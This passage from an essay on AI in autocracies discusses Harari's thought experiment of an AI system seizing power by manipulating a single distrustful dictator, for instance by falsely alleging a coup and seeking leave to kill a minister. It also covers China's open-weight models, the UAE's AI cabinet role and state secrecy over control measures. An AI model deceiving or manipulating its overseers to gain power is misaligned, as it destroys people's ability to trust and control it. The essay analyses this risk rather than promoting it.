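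The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are especially vulnerable to AI. An AI system trying to take power in a dictatorship might need to manipulate only one distrustful person, whereas in a democracy it would have to influence a parliament, courts, newspapers and many other institutions that check one another. Harari compares such a system to Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard and controlled the information that reached the emperor on Capri. He imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator in the night, accuses the defence minister of planning a coup and asks for permission to kill him. If the dictator always trusts the algorithm, he becomes its puppet, but he may have no better source of information.

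This is a thought experiment, and no ruler is known to have fallen this way. Rulers also have defences. Many run several security services that spy on one another, and they could do the same with AI systems, though systems built on the same model might share the same faults. Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed, reportedly after a relative got a warning through to him. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats who use AI for surveillance still need people to enforce their orders, and those people can disobey. That would make it harder for an AI system to rule in its own name, but it would help much less if the police believed the orders came from the ruler.

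The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, is moving towards the kind of reliance on AI that worries Harari. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. The ruling family therefore has a much more direct stake in G42 than Xi has in DeepSeek. G42 published a safety framework in February 2025, but the framework concentrated on biological threats and cyberattacks. The company's models were well behind the frontier, so the family had little reason yet to fear losing control of them.

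### Open models and the race with the United States

China's support for open models is the strongest evidence that its leaders do not put control first. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source in the same speech in which he called for human control. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China suggests in DigiChina's forum that one reason for this support is that cheap open models could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Officials may also think that today's models are too weak to threaten the Party. If so, they would probably become less willing to allow open releases as the models improve, and DeepSeek's new approval process may be an early sign of this.

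Competition also pushes China's government to move quickly. In 2025 it set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In February 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, called for faster progress on several fronts, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). When American executives proposed slowing down, the *Global Times* accused them of trying to protect their lead. Xi also has a personal reason to hurry if he fears that falling behind the United States would endanger the regime.

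The published rules may also not cover the systems that matter most to Xi personally. China's security agencies have publicly warned about American models and about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, but they reveal almost nothing about their own AI. The government keeps secret the test results and failures of the systems that guard the leadership and help command the army, as well as how much it spends on controls for them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it is investing heavily in such controls or has only written about them.
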